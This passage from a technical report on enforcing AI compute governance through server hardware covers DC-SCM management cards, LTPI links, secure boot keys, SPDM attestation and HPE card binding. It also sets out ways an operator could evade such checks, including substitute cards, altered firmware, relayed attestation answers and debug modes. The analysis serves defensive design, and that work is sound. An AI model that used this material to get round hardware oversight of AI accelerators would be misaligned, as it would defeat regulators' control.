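| 500 Mbit/s | Intel's maximum | 0.32 µs | 3.3–4.9 ms |
| 800 Mbit/s | Lattice's maximum (2022) | 0.2 µs | 2.0–3.1 ms |

Even the slowest transfer takes less than a tenth of a second. A 32-byte challenge and a 96-byte signature would add 32 transactions, or about 3%. A chain four times as long, which post-quantum signatures might require, would take up to 0.4 seconds at the slowest speed. The link could also be faster than these figures, because Intel describes a tag in each data frame that matches replies to requests, so a design could have several requests under way at once.

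The time a chip needs to compute a signature may matter more than the transfer time. The OCP reference code has allowed 10 milliseconds for a data-channel transaction since an update in May 2025. A designer who expects a slower chip should have the BMC write the request in one transaction and read the answer in a later one.

The data channel has a more serious limitation for checking a card. In Lattice's design the BMC always starts the transactions, so the board cannot use the channel to fetch the card's certificates. The card would have to read the board's challenge from the board's memory and write its evidence there. For a governance check, the board should keep the host off until valid evidence arrives, because otherwise a card could pass by sending nothing.

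Tunnelled I2C could avoid this limitation. Lattice's newer reference design allows either end to start an I2C exchange, and its feature list includes verification with MCTP, a standard protocol for carrying messages between management chips. I2C needs nine clock cycles per byte, including the acknowledgement, so a 4,096-byte chain would take at least 0.37 seconds at 100 kHz or 0.09 seconds at 400 kHz. Message headers and tunnelling pauses would add to this, but a server that takes minutes to start could accommodate the delay. In Lattice's 2022 design, tunnelled I2C needs a link of at least 400 Mbit/s, so the designer would have to ensure that both ends support that speed.

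At least two companies, AMI and Lattice, have worked on attestation over LTPI. McCarthy announced a demonstration by the two that was to show platform attestation between a card and a simulated host board. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice OCP Ready Solutions for DC-SCM and HPM CPLD Connectivity* also lists a video about device attestation over the link. This work supports the calculation above, but the root of trust in McCarthy's demonstration was on the card, so the card may have been checking the board. A board that checks its card would need a trusted component of its own.

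A successful exchange would not protect later frames, because LTPI would still use the same unkeyed CRC. Any later message from the card that the board relies on, such as a licence to run the AI chips, needs its own signature. The board should also repeat the authentication whenever the link restarts, because the new set-up does not prove that the same card is still connected.

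## Whether a compliant card without governance firmware would work

A DC-SCM without governance firmware would probably run the server if it supports the host board. The start-up sequence and the LTPI link include compatibility checks, but neither depends on governance firmware. A card can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as lacking software for the board or using the connector's pins differently. An operator can solve most of these problems by choosing a suitable card or paying a manufacturer to adapt one, so a verifier shouldn't rely on them to prevent substitution.

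### What conformity to the standard covers

The Argus specification by Nguyen and colleagues follows DC-SCM 2.0 and gives a good idea of what conformity means. It covers the card's dimensions and mounting points, pins and electrical signals, power-up sequence and external sockets. It also includes firmware requirements for discovering the host board, managing the server and using the root of trust in firmware attestation. It excludes the host board, the chassis and the chip makers' proprietary details.

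None of these items concerns rules set by anyone other than the server's owner, so a card could meet all of them and still be uncontrolled.

OCP also has a recognition programme for products, but its criteria concern designs rather than firmware. The Open Compute Project's *Product Recognition Program* requires an "OCP Accepted" product to comply fully with an approved specification and have public design files. An "OCP Inspired" product must also comply fully, but its design files need not be public. Products must also meet at least three of OCP's general principles, such as efficiency and openness. The Open Compute Project's *About the Solution Providers* gives the minimum as four.

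The Open Compute Project's listing for one accepted card, *PEGATRON OCP DC-SCM 2.0*, includes the BMC chip, the sockets and an optional TPM, but not who signs the firmware. A verifier who saw the "OCP Accepted" label would therefore learn little about the card's software and couldn't assume that the card had a TPM.

### Programmes that do examine firmware

Reviewers in other Open Compute Project (OCP) programmes do examine firmware, but for security problems or openness. For example, an OCP checklist for Open System Firmware (OSF) leads to a certificate that a platform is "OSF Ready". Reviewers examine a package that includes source code and documentation. The checklist defines the "owner" as the owner of the physical machine.

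The Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) has a wider scope. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the perspective of NCC Group, a company that carries out the reviews. Reviewers start with a threat model, a description of the attacks the product should withstand, and then look for vulnerabilities within components. Broader reviews also cover the interactions between components, and the broadest add resistance to physical attack.

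A S.A.F.E. review does not give a pass or fail. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim an endorsement. Each endorsement applies to one combination of product and firmware, and a new firmware release needs a follow-up review. AMI (2025) reports that it has completed two S.A.F.E. reviews.

OCP published a more specific set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) calls for vendors to sign all production firmware and use a dedicated root of trust. The root of trust must measure the firmware, and the device must provide the measurements on request. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a S.A.F.E. review against these requirements can confirm compliance, not just record that a review took place.

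A card without governance firmware could satisfy all of this. The programmes could still help a regulator, because a reviewer who already examines a particular firmware release could also test its governance functions. The regulator would have to ask for a threat model that treats the operator as a possible attacker, and approve the card only if the result is published, because the vendor could otherwise keep an unfavourable report private.

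### Practical limits on interchangeability

Two cards can comply with the same DC-SCM revision but not fit the same slot. The Argus card lies flat, in line with the host board, while the Tahoe card stands upright. Kondapalli and colleagues also extend the upright format to servers one rack unit high, although DC-SCM 2.0 defines it only for taller servers.

The connector also introduces differences. *DC-SCI Pin Definition*, a working file from 2021 and 2022, gives many pins several alternative functions, and some functions change when one card serves two hosts. Individual companies requested some of these alternatives. One wanted two USB connections to work in a different direction, which the file describes as very atypical. HPE asked for USB 3 on pins intended for a PCIe link.

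Argus marks the outgoing pins for four PCIe lanes "NC", presumably "not connected". On another card, some of those pins might carry video or a second LTPI link. A board that needs either function would not get it from an Argus card, though the server might still start.

The TPM can cause a similar problem. Some hosts reach it through a dedicated connection, and others share the boot flash's connection. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a more universal card could include a switch that firmware sets after identifying the board. Without the switch, some hosts might have no usable TPM, and a verifier relying on the TPM's boot record would receive no evidence.

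The related host board specifications similarly allow a compliant board to omit features that are recommended but not required, as the Open Compute Project explained in its March 2023 slides. For example, one specification recommends six connectors of a certain type for PCIe cables. A board with fewer still complies, but it might not work in a different application. The same rule may not apply to cards, because a separate group writes the DC-SCM specification.

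LTPI gives each on/off signal a numbered position, and both logic chips must interpret each position the same way. The Argus map has 40 positions, of which 25 carry named signals, 9 are reserved and 6 are for internal use. Position 22 among the normal-latency signals selects the host's boot flash. If the logic on another board used position 22 for something else, the link could start normally even though the board misinterpreted the signal.

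A card that adapts its logic to the board's FRU record, as Antmicro's does, avoids much of this work if the record is complete.

The BMC firmware also has to know where the board's sensors, fans and power supplies are. Kondapalli and colleagues claim that the Tahoe card can work with any host board that complies with DC-SCM, but also say that it needs compatible OpenBMC firmware. Someone still has to write and test support for each board. With incomplete support, a server might start but run its fans too fast or fail to report a fault. An operator might tolerate this on a few machines but probably not across a whole data centre.

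The host's UEFI firmware, which many cards store, also has to match the board and its processors. The card from Flex (2025) has two 64 MB flash chips for this firmware and two 256 MB chips for the BMC firmware. A replacement card without a suitable UEFI image would power up and run its BMC, but the host would probably not start.

These flash chips and the root of trust sit on a module that Flex lists separately from the main card, and Flex lists the TPM separately too. The Argus TPM is also on a removable module, held by a tamper-proof screw. A verifier should therefore record the identity of the root-of-trust chip itself, because the card's serial number might stay the same when a technician replaces a module.

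A manufacturer can also limit interchangeability on purpose, as HPE does when it binds a card to a host board. But most of the other limits exist because standardisation is incomplete, and the industry is trying to remove them. The Open Compute Project's *MHS* page lists a workstream called Modular Plug and Play, led by engineers from Dell and HPE. If it succeeds, more cards, including uncontrolled ones, will work without adaptation.

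### Four cases for a verifier

The table applies if the approved firmware signs a count of the server's AI accelerators and keeps them off without a licence. Each card's root of trust must also have a unique identity and be able to sign measurements of the firmware.

| Case | Would the server start? | Governance function lost | Evidence that would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another maker's card | Yes, if the card supports the board and has suitable host firmware | Count and licence check | Maker, device identity and firmware measurements; usually part number and appearance |
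| Same model with different firmware | Yes, if the card accepts the firmware's signature and the firmware supports the board | Count and licence check | Device identity and firmware measurements, but not maker, part number or appearance |
| Approved card moved from another server | Yes, if its firmware suits the new board; a bound system might refuse it | Neither in the new server, but both in the old one if its next card is uncontrolled | Pairing of card and board, but not device identity or firmware measurements |
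| Original card with altered firmware | Yes, if the card accepts the firmware's signature | Whichever function the change removed | Firmware measurements, but not device identity, serial number or appearance |

A card from another maker is the easiest to recognise. If it proves that it runs approved firmware, the verifier can add it to the list of acceptable cards.

A moved card is harder to judge because everything on it is genuine. Technicians have good reasons to move a working card from a broken server, but the card's report may then describe a different server from the one in the verifier's records. A signed report should identify the host board and the accelerators as well as the card, and a licence should specify the hardware it covers. The verifier also needs to follow up on the server that lost its card.

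If someone alters the firmware on the original card, an inspector would still find the right serial number and unbroken seals. A check designed only to detect swapped cards would miss the change, even though governance could be lost just as it would be with a foreign card. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the firmware, including the parts of the root of trust that the maker can update. If those parts have been compromised, they could produce false measurements for everything above them.

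The server starts in all four cases under fairly ordinary conditions, so a successful start is poor evidence of control. A missing or incorrect signed report is much better evidence of an uncontrolled substitute, provided that the verifier investigates when no report arrives and doesn't wait for the card to report its own replacement.

### Whose keys secure boot enforces

Secure boot establishes only that the holder of an accepted key signed the firmware. The card refuses unsigned code, so an operator can't simply install a different image. But whether secure boot prevents the use of firmware without governance functions depends on who chose the keys and what that person was willing to sign.

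The keys in the Argus root of trust are permanent, but the manufacturer can still sign a new image. It might sell one version of its firmware with governance functions and another without, perhaps for a country with different rules. The card would accept either version if it had a valid signature. A verifier therefore has to approve particular firmware images instead of accepting any image a trusted manufacturer has signed.

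Hummel prefers an arrangement in which both the vendor and the customer sign. The card then runs the firmware only if

Verify(vendor key, firmware) AND Verify(customer key, firmware) = true

Neither the vendor nor its customer can install firmware alone, which helps protect against a stolen vendor key or a dishonest employee. This protects a regulator less, because the two could agree to sign an image without the governance functions.

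A regulator could require a third signature on approved cards:

Verify(vendor key, firmware) AND Verify(customer key, firmware) AND Verify(regulator key, firmware) = true

Secure boot would make it much harder to alter the firmware on the original card, but it wouldn't stop someone from using another card, with its own keys, in the same slot. For the server to require an approved card, something outside the card has to check the card's attestation.

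A vendor could make hidden versions easier to notice by keeping a signing transparency log, a public list of every firmware image it has signed. Hummel recommends one but does not require it. A verifier could compare the log with the list of approved images and ask about any difference. The log would show that an image existed, but not which servers ran it.

### Why owners want their own keys and open firmware

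An operator may want to control a card's keys to make security repairs rather than to avoid rules. Hummel requires that customers be able to update processor microcode without needing help from any company except the processor's maker. Each additional company adds delay, and if one goes out of business, customers might be unable to fix a vulnerability. The same argument applies to the firmware on a management card, which may stay in service for several generations of servers.

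Owner-controlled keys let a company such as Cloudflare, which maintains its own BMC firmware, install a tested build across different machines. The owner can also use them to require a second signature on updates, so that a compromised vendor could not send malicious ones to the whole fleet without the owner's approval.

Open firmware has similar advantages. The Argus BMC runs OpenBMC, and its root of trust uses an open-source project from the chip's maker, ASPEED. Owners can inspect this code, remove services they don't need and hire someone else to maintain it. Flex supplies OpenBMC by default but offers to qualify other management software on request. A rule that allowed only one vendor's closed firmware would remove these options and might leave servers less secure.

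Published source code can also help the verifier. If everyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, the verifier can read the code, compile it and calculate the measurement that a card running the approved image should report, without relying on the vendor to say what that image contains.

Owner control and governance conflict mainly over who can approve an update. Suppose a serious vulnerability becomes public on a Friday and the regulator's signing office is closed until Monday. If every card requires the regulator's signature, all the servers remain exposed over the weekend. Alternatively, the owner could install an urgent fix immediately and the card would report the new measurement. The verifier would then have a fixed period to approve the image or demand its removal. This is safer for the owner but lets a dishonest operator briefly run unapproved firmware, so the designer has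 to set the period according to how much unreported use would matter.

### Genuine cards with flawed firmware

Security reviews, such as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, have found serious flaws in widely used BMC firmware, so even a genuine card may not behave as intended. Start-up measurements identify the firmware the card loaded, but they may stay the same if someone later exploits a flaw in the running firmware.

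A verifier's list of approved firmware therefore needs regular updates. When a vendor fixes a serious flaw, the verifier should set a date after which it no longer accepts the old version. Hummel also requires rollback protection, which stops a device from loading an older version over a newer one. Without it, an operator could reinstall an image that the regulator once approved but no longer trusts, and its signature would still be valid.

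## Making the host board authenticate the card

A host board could keep the processors or AI accelerators off until its card had proved its identity and which firmware it was running. The Argus start-up list has no such step, but published standards define most of the messages the step would need.

The main standard is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one component in a server authenticate another and request measurements of its firmware. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), from DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol, defines the requester as the component that sends requests and the responder as the one that replies. Palmer and colleagues add rules for using such a protocol throughout a server, and allow the verifier to be in the main processor, a trusted BMC, or a dedicated device or service. On a server with a DC-SCM,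 a verifier in the BMC would be part of the card it was meant to check.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes the usual arrangement. A server has one main root of trust, which verifies the system firmware and the peripherals, and each peripheral has its own root of trust that reports on it. A DC-SCM carries the main root of trust. To check the card, the board would have to treat it as a peripheral and would need a trusted component of its own. Under SPDM, the card could still check the board, because two components can query each other over separate connections.

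### Giving the card an identity

In the scheme that Palmer and colleagues describe, every device has a random secret that no other device shares. The device derives an identity key pair from it, which they compare to a "trustworthy serial number". The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. The device then generates a second pair, the attestation key, for signing evidence, and uses its identity key to certify it. This gives a chain that a verifier can follow:

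manufacturer's root key → card's identity key → card's attestation key

The attestation key can depend on the firmware and the owner:

attestation key = KeyGen(device secret, hash(firmware), hash(owner's key))

The last two inputs are optional. If a card uses the firmware hash, its attestation key changes with each firmware update, so a board that stored this key would reject the card after a routine update. The board should store the identity key instead. On some devices, the identity key also changes when the first layer of updatable firmware changes, so the designer should choose a card whose identity key is permanent.

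Manufacturers can generate the secret in their own equipment and load it into the device, which is faster on a production line. Palmer and colleagues recommend that the device generate the secret itself, because it then never has to leave the chip, and require manufacturers to report which method they used. A verifier should insist on secrets generated in the device, since anyone with a copy of the secret could produce the card's signatures on other hardware.

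Manufacturers should also audit how many certificates they sign. A regulator could compare this number with the number of approved cards built. An unexplained surplus of certificates might mean that a certified key exists outside an approved card.

The device's owner can add a certificate chain or replace the manufacturer's, so an operator could certify an uncontrolled card. SPDM offers a practical compromise, because a device can store up to eight chains in numbered slots. The operator's chain could occupy one slot and the regulator's another. The board would have to check who issued the chain, because the slot number alone doesn't show this.

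### Storing the accepted issuers on the board

The board needs a list of issuers whose certificates it accepts, and the card must not be able to change that list. The simplest design stores a 48-byte SHA-384 hash of each issuer's public key in one-time-programmable memory. But a permanent list can't accommodate a new manufacturer or drop an issuer whose key has leaked.

A more flexible board would permanently store one key, held by the regulator or someone it trusts, and accept signed lists:

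accept list if Verify(permanent key, list ‖ version, signature) = true AND version > stored version

The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined. The version comparison stops the board from accepting an old list that still includes a revoked issuer. The card can safely deliver the list because it can't forge the signature, but it might fail to deliver a new list. A remote service should therefore ask the board to sign its current list version and follow up if that version is out of date.

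Expiry dates are a poor substitute for this list. DMTF recommends that the certificate in the default slot expire in the year 9999, and a small chip on the board may lack a reliable clock for checking other dates.

A manufacturer's root key may authenticate every card the company makes, including models without governance firmware. An issuer that certifies only approved cards would let the board distinguish them from the rest. Either way, the board shouldn't automatically trust the first card installed. Palmer and colleagues list this as a common acceptance rule, but it would let the operator choose the trusted card. Someone the verifier trusts should set up the board before delivery.

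The board can handle approved firmware in the same way, by accepting a signed list of measurements. Manufacturers can publish these reference values in a standard format called CoRIM, which NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers for the company's network devices.

### One exchange, message by message

In the following exchange, the board is the requester and the card is the responder. Even the slowest LTPI link has enough capacity for this exchange.

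| Step | Board sends | Card answers with | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET_VERSION | SPDM versions it supports | Nothing it can trust yet |
| 2 | GET_CAPABILITIES | Its features, such as signed measurements | Nothing it can trust yet |
| 3 | NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | Chosen hash and signature methods | Nothing it can trust yet |
| 4 | GET_DIGESTS | A hash of each certificate chain | Whether it has seen the chain before |
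| 5 | GET_CERTIFICATE | The chain from the requested slot | An accepted issuer has certified this public key, although anyone could copy the chain |
| 6 | CHALLENGE, with a new 32-byte random number | CHALLENGE_AUTH, with a hash of the chain, the card's own random number and a signature | The responder can use the matching private key now, and nobody has altered the earlier messages |
| 7 | GET_MEASUREMENTS, with another random number and a request for a signature | MEASUREMENTS, with firmware measurements and a signature | The holder of the key reports these measurements now |

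The signature in step 6 covers the conversation up to that point:

transcript = messages from steps 1–5 ‖ challenge ‖ answer without its signature

signature = Sign(card's private key, transcript)

The board keeps its own copy of the transcript and accepts the answer only if

Verify(card's public key, board's transcript, signature) = true

This check protects the first three steps after the fact. If someone between the board and the card removed a strong signature method from the negotiation, the two transcripts would differ and the check would fail.

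The random number prevents the board from accepting a recording of an old response. A 32-byte number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the board is very unlikely to repeat one by chance. But the board needs a good source of randomness. If its generator restarted with the same sequence after each power loss, the board would repeat earlier challenges.

After a restart, the board can save time by using a stored copy of the card's certificate chain. Palmer and colleagues allow this because a device that has copied the chain will still fail the challenge. The board must therefore repeat the challenge even when it has already stored the card's chain.

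The challenge can also request a single hash of all the measurements:

summary = hash(measurement 1 ‖ measurement 2 ‖ … ‖ measurement n)

This would be enough for a board that accepts only a few exact firmware combinations. Separate measurements show which part has changed, so a technician may find them more useful. DMTF recommends completing a challenge before the first measurement request, because the measurement request clears the transcript and would otherwise leave the certificate messages unauthenticated.

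### Approved, assigned and running the right firmware

The board has to establish whether the card is approved, whether it is the one assigned to this board, and whether it is running the required firmware now. Each answer uses different evidence:

approved = accepted issuer AND valid certificate chain AND valid answer to the challenge

assigned = (card's identity key = identity key recorded for this board)

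right firmware = valid measurement signature AND measurements on the approved list

The board should report the result of each test separately. A spare card fitted during a repair might fail only the second test, while the original card with altered firmware might fail only the third. If the board reported a single pass or fail, the verifier couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The firmware result depends on what the card measures. Palmer and colleagues require measurements of everything that affects the device's security, including configuration data. They exclude data that changes often but doesn't affect security, because those changes would make a good device fail. They also suggest measuring the flash chip's serial number, which would reveal a replaced chip.

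A card with several chips may need more than one exchange, because the OCP model doesn't require a device that authenticates itself to verify other devices attached to it. The CPLD on an Argus card, for example, would need to supply its own evidence. The designer could avoid this by choosing a card whose root of trust measures every chip that matters.

The measurements also have to be current. OCP's SPDM profile (its list of required features) requires a device to take new measurements for every request. But firmware in external flash could change after it is measured and before the card runs it, so Palmer and colleagues require the device to validate external firmware on every read. The Argus root of trust can monitor and filter traffic to the flash chips in real time, which should help, although Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that it validates every read.

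Debugging features need their own check, because they can let someone read or change a chip's memory without changing the firmware hashes. SPDM has a standard measurement for the device's mode. The board should reject a card in debug mode even if all its other measurements are correct.

### Releasing the host or the accelerators

Palmer and colleagues describe a method called a split reset. The server holds its main data bus, such as PCIe, in reset while devices start their own processors and answer questions. This normally protects the server from an untrustworthy device. A board could use a similar method to keep its processors or accelerators away from an uncontrolled card:

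start = card's power grant AND card passed the check

The second signal must come from the board. It must also be false whenever the board's logic powers up, including after a virtual reseat. Otherwise the previous card's result could carry over to the next card.

The host board can keep the processors from starting until it has authenticated the card, which prevents anyone from running software on them first. If it blocks only the accelerators, technicians can still start the host to diagnose a fault or update the card, but the accelerators then need power or reset signals that the host can't override.

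Palmer and colleagues also allow everything to leave reset at once, provided the server stays harmless until the check finishes. This option is weaker for governance because the operator controls most of the software that would have to keep the server harmless.

OCP's rules leave many decisions to the server's owner. A governance check needs stricter versions of several of them:

| Subject | OCP rule | Rule for a governance check |
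|---|---|---|
| Signed answer to a challenge | Mandatory, although optional in SPDM | Mandatory, through an issuer on the board's list |
| Signed measurements | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Comparison with a list of expected devices and firmware | Optional | Mandatory |
| Device that cannot provide evidence | Owner decides whether to admit it | Processors or accelerators stay off |
| First answer after power-on | Recommended within 15 seconds | No answer within the time limit counts as a failure |
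| Change in the device's state, such as a reset | Device must signal the change or count it, and the full exchange must be repeated | Same, with the previous pass cancelled immediately |

The time limit should allow for the slowest approved card. The BMC may still be loading its operating system after 15 seconds, so it is probably better for the card's root of trust to respond.

### Choosing a place for the verifier

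The verifier's location determines which keys it can protect and whether it can stop the server. The table assumes the Argus power sequence, in which the card receives power before the board's standby circuits do.

| Verifier | Keys it needs | Earliest start | Power to refuse | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic on the board | Accepted issuers' keys | With standby power, or earlier if the designer adds a supply | Keeps processors or accelerators off | Host software, and changes to the card between checks |
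| Separate root of trust on the board | Accepted issuers' keys and its own identity key | With standby power, or earlier if the designer adds a supply | Keeps processors or accelerators off and can protect the board's firmware | Host software it does not measure, and changes to the card between checks |
| Host processor's boot verification | Hash of the UEFI signer's key | After the card grants host power | Does not run the UEFI firmware | The card's identity and BMC firmware |
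| Accelerator | Accepted issuers' keys and its own identity key | Usually after host power | Does not accept work | The card, unless messages can reach it |
| Remote service | Issuers' keys and records for all servers | After the server connects to the network | Withholds a licence or reports the server | The physical location of the answering card, and events while the server is offline |

The board's programmable logic is an obvious candidate for authenticating the card because it already switches on the processors' power supplies. But the designer would have to add circuits for signatures, certificates and random numbers, which might not fit on a small chip. The chip would also need its own private key to prove to an outsider that it had checked the card.

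A separate root of trust adds a chip to every board but suits the task better. It can store the necessary keys securely, check the card before the host starts and sign a report for a remote service. It would have to meet OCP's requirements for other roots of trust, including tamper protection and secure boot.

#### The host processor

Intel Boot Guard and AMD Platform Secure Boot let a processor verify its boot firmware independently of the card. The server's manufacturer stores a hash of its public key in permanent fuses. When the server starts, trusted code from the chip maker reads the first stage of the UEFI firmware and checks

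hash(supplied key) = stored hash AND Verify(supplied key, first stage, signature) = true

If the manufacturer has enabled enforcement, the processor doesn't run firmware that fails verification. The first firmware stage must then verify the next one. This follows the principle in the Open Compute Project secure boot specification that hardware must protect the reference used to check changeable firmware.

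This check alone doesn't identify the card, because any card with a correctly signed UEFI image would pass, whatever its BMC was running. But a manufacturer could add an SPDM requester to the UEFI firmware to authenticate the card before the operating system starts. The processor's signature check would then protect the requester's code, even though the Argus card supplies it.

This design also requires the manufacturer to set and lock the fuses before delivery, and the processor to reject old UEFI versions that lack the SPDM check. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer not to sign another version that lacks the check. On Argus the TPM is on the card too, so the board needs another place to store any secret that the UEFI requester uses.

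#### The accelerator

An accelerator that checked the card could refuse work even after someone moved the accelerator to another board. This would put the decision in the hardware that the rule is meant to control, but the accelerator's maker would have to add a requester, an issuer list and a way to communicate with the card.

Messages between the accelerator and the card would probably pass through the host or another management chip. SPDM signatures would reveal any changes to the messages, but the accelerator still couldn't determine which slot the answering card occupied. It might be better for the accelerator to query a root of trust on the board, which could report its own identity and the result of its check on the card.

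#### A remote service

A remote service can maintain long lists of cards and firmware and compare results from many servers. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the company's approach for data-centre machines, designed to work with SPDM, TPMs and Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. Sun proposes SPDM attestation through Redfish for OpenBMC, so that administrators can check devices more easily.

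In both cases the service works for the server's owner. A regulator would need its own service or one run by someone it trusts. The evidence could use the format in the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, which wraps SPDM evidence in a signed token. Each token should include a new challenge from the service so that the operator can't submit an old token.

A remote service can't directly keep a server off. It could issue short-lived licences, but something in the server would have to enforce them. The strongest combination is probably a root of trust on the board that controls the accelerators and a remote service that checks its signed reports. The root of trust can act before the network is available, and the service can detect when a server stops reporting.

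### Protecting the verifier from the card

A check that runs on the board is useful only if the card can't replace the checking code. Nguyen and colleagues give the Argus card JTAG, an SPI connection to the board's logic and, in the example wiring, an I2C bus. These connections let an operator repair thousands of boards remotely, so removing every connection would be expensive.

Putting the check in a separate chip would still let the operator update the ordinary power-sequencing logic. The checking chip would accept only updates signed by someone the verifier trusts. The signal that finally releases the processors or accelerators must pass through the checking chip. Otherwise a change to the ordinary logic could make the board ignore a failed check.

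The checking chip also needs the following protections:

- It verifies the signature on every update itself, whichever connection delivers the update.
- It rejects versions older than the one it is running.
- Its JTAG interface is permanently locked or has no connection to the card.
- Its issuer list and private key are in memory that the card cannot write or read.
- The card cannot change its supply voltage or clock.

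The last item follows from the OCP principle that voltage manipulation must not defeat secure boot. In the Argus example wiring, the card can communicate with the board's digital voltage regulators, so the checking chip should have a power supply whose settings the card can't change.

If the UEFI firmware contains the verifier, the processor's debugging interface also needs protection, because Argus can expose it to the BMC over JTAG. Palmer and colleagues require hardware to make dangerous debug settings visible to the verifier. For a governance check, the manufacturer should disable these settings on production processors or require a trusted signature to enable them.

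With a strict lock, the operator might have to replace every board if the checking chip has a flaw and its update key is lost. The designer should therefore keep a recovery copy of the firmware in the chip and give at least one other trusted organisation a backup update key.

### Tying the answer to the connector

A valid SPDM answer proves that a device with an approved key took part, but not that the device is in the slot. Forwarding messages is normal in a server. Palmer and colleagues, for instance, expect a PCIe bridge to pass questions and answers between a verifier and a drive. The signature stays valid because the bridge doesn't change the messages. Similarly, a check that relied only on a genuine key could accept an answer from a genuine card in another machine.

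When the requester already has the device's public key, DMTF's SPDM standard relies on the transport layer that carries its messages to identify the device. The designer therefore has to ensure that the response comes from the hardware in the slot.

It would help to connect the board's checking chip directly to the card's root of trust, with no BMC or other updatable chip between them. Approved cards should also answer a board's challenge only when it arrives through this connection, never over the network. The verifier would then have fewer places to protect, but would still need to account for approved cards that are not in use.

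The signed answer should name the board too. SPDM's challenge answer has an optional field of up to 1,024 bytes for additional data, and the signature covers it. An approved card could authenticate the board it is plugged into and put that board's identity in this field. The checking chip would accept the answer only if

board identity in the signed answer = checking chip's own board identity

The card can't take this identity from the unsigned FRU record, so the board authentication that Argus leaves optional would have to be mandatory.

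The board must also verify that its commands come from the device that answered. SPDM can set up a secure session, in which the two sides agree on temporary keys and use them to authenticate later messages. If the board accepts the power grant only within this session, a different device in the slot can't issue a valid grant with its own keys. That device might still forward messages from the approved card, so the connection still needs protection.

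Measuring the response time reveals little about how far away the card is. A signal in a cable travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a card 100 metres away adds only about one microsecond to the round trip. A one-millisecond variation in the time to produce a signature would hide a distance of about 100 kilometres. A timing test would need a separate, very fast exchange between specially designed chips, which ordinary SPDM messages don't provide.

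A cryptographic message alone cannot prove that a circuit board is physically present. A designer who needs high confidence should combine signed identities, a direct connection, a tamper-resistant enclosure and occasional inspections. A remote service could also flag for investigation any card that appears to answer for two servers at once.

### Which parts already exist

The protocol is mature. ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard in *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF's *libspdm* is an open-source reference implementation of versions 1.0 to 1.4, so the designer of a checking chip wouldn't have to write the protocol code from scratch.

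Products that respond to SPDM requests are also available. NVIDIA lists SPDM support in several network and switch chips and in its external root of trust. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* covers a network card with its own BMC, where a remote party can query the external root of trust that accompanies the BMC. This is close to what verifying a DC-SCM would require, but the documented procedure collects evidence and doesn't make a host board withhold power.

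A device can support SPDM without supporting OCP's profile. The profile requires version 1.2 or later, but NVIDIA (2025) describes a procedure for collecting device measurements with version 1.1. A buyer should therefore ask which SPDM version and features the device supports.

Boards and their permanent keys may stay in service for many years, so newer versions of SPDM also matter. Version 1.4 adds post-quantum signatures and separate groups of certificate slots for different signature methods, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025). A new board could store both a conventional and a post-quantum issuer key, then stop accepting the conventional one if it became unsafe.

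The requester on the board is less developed. OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, part of an open root-of-trust project, requires devices to use SPDM when they send requests to components below them or respond to a system above them. A root of trust that does both could check the card and report the result to a remote service. It would still need the issuer list, the protected update process and the physical power control.

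Two designs therefore remain proposals. In one, the host board requires SPDM evidence from its DC-SCM and keeps the accelerators off without it. In the other, the accelerator checks the management card before accepting work. Processor boot verification already exists in products, but it checks the host firmware and would need an added requester to check the card. A manufacturer could build the host board design largely from existing parts, but the combination is untested, and the manufacturer would still have to show that neither the card nor the operator can bypass it.

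## Binding a card to a board and handling repairs

HPE already sells servers that record which card belongs with which host board, a relationship the company calls binding. On some ProLiant Gen12 models, the card checks the board whenever the server starts, and an administrator has to renew the binding after a repair. The check helps an owner notice that someone has changed the board. The check gives a regulator much less assurance, because the operator holds the credentials needed to renew the binding.

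### How HPE's binding works

The card in these servers carries Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), HPE's BMC. According to the *HPE iLO 7 User Guide* (HPE, 2025), iLO verifies the host board's integrity on every boot. If the check fails, iLO logs it and follows a policy that an administrator can set. "Halt Boot On SPDM Failure" stops the server from starting, while "No Policy" lets it start normally. The first policy's name suggests that the check uses SPDM, but HPE's description doesn't specify the keys or measurements.

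Binding through iLO's web interface takes four steps:

1. An administrator with the "Recovery Set" privilege switches the server off. iLO keeps running on standby power.
2. The administrator selects "Bind DC-SCM with HPM" and confirms.
3. iLO cycles the auxiliary power and resets.
4. The administrator logs in again and checks the log for a successful binding.

HPE's default administrator role for single sign-on does not include Recovery Set, so an owner can limit re-binding to a few people.

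Management software can do the same through Redfish by sending the RebindHPM command and reading the board's verification status, which should be "Success". Someone then disconnects and restores the mains power. HPE also lists a security jumper among the prerequisites, which might require a visit to the server, but HPE's wording is unclear.

The RebindHPM command has no payload, so it includes no reason for the repair and no third-party approval. iLO accepts the command from any account with the right privileges, provided the server's own state meets certain conditions.

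### Replacing the card or the board

The login needed to bind a card to a host board depends on which part is new. In its maintenance guide for the DL320 Gen12, HPE (2026) tells technicians to bind a new card with the login printed on the tag that comes with it. If the host board is new, they need the customer's existing login, because the old card stays in the server.

HPE's Redfish instructions contradict this by requiring a new card with a new board. The maintenance guide is probably the better authority for the DL320, because it is specific to that model, dates from May 2026 and gives full steps for binding the existing card to a new board. An HPE support document, republished by the defect-tracking service BugZero, gives the same procedure for six Gen12 models, with one exception. If the customer has lost the login for an iLO 6 card, HPE sends a new card as well as the board. The Redfish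 page mentions iLO 6, so its general rule may have come from this exception.

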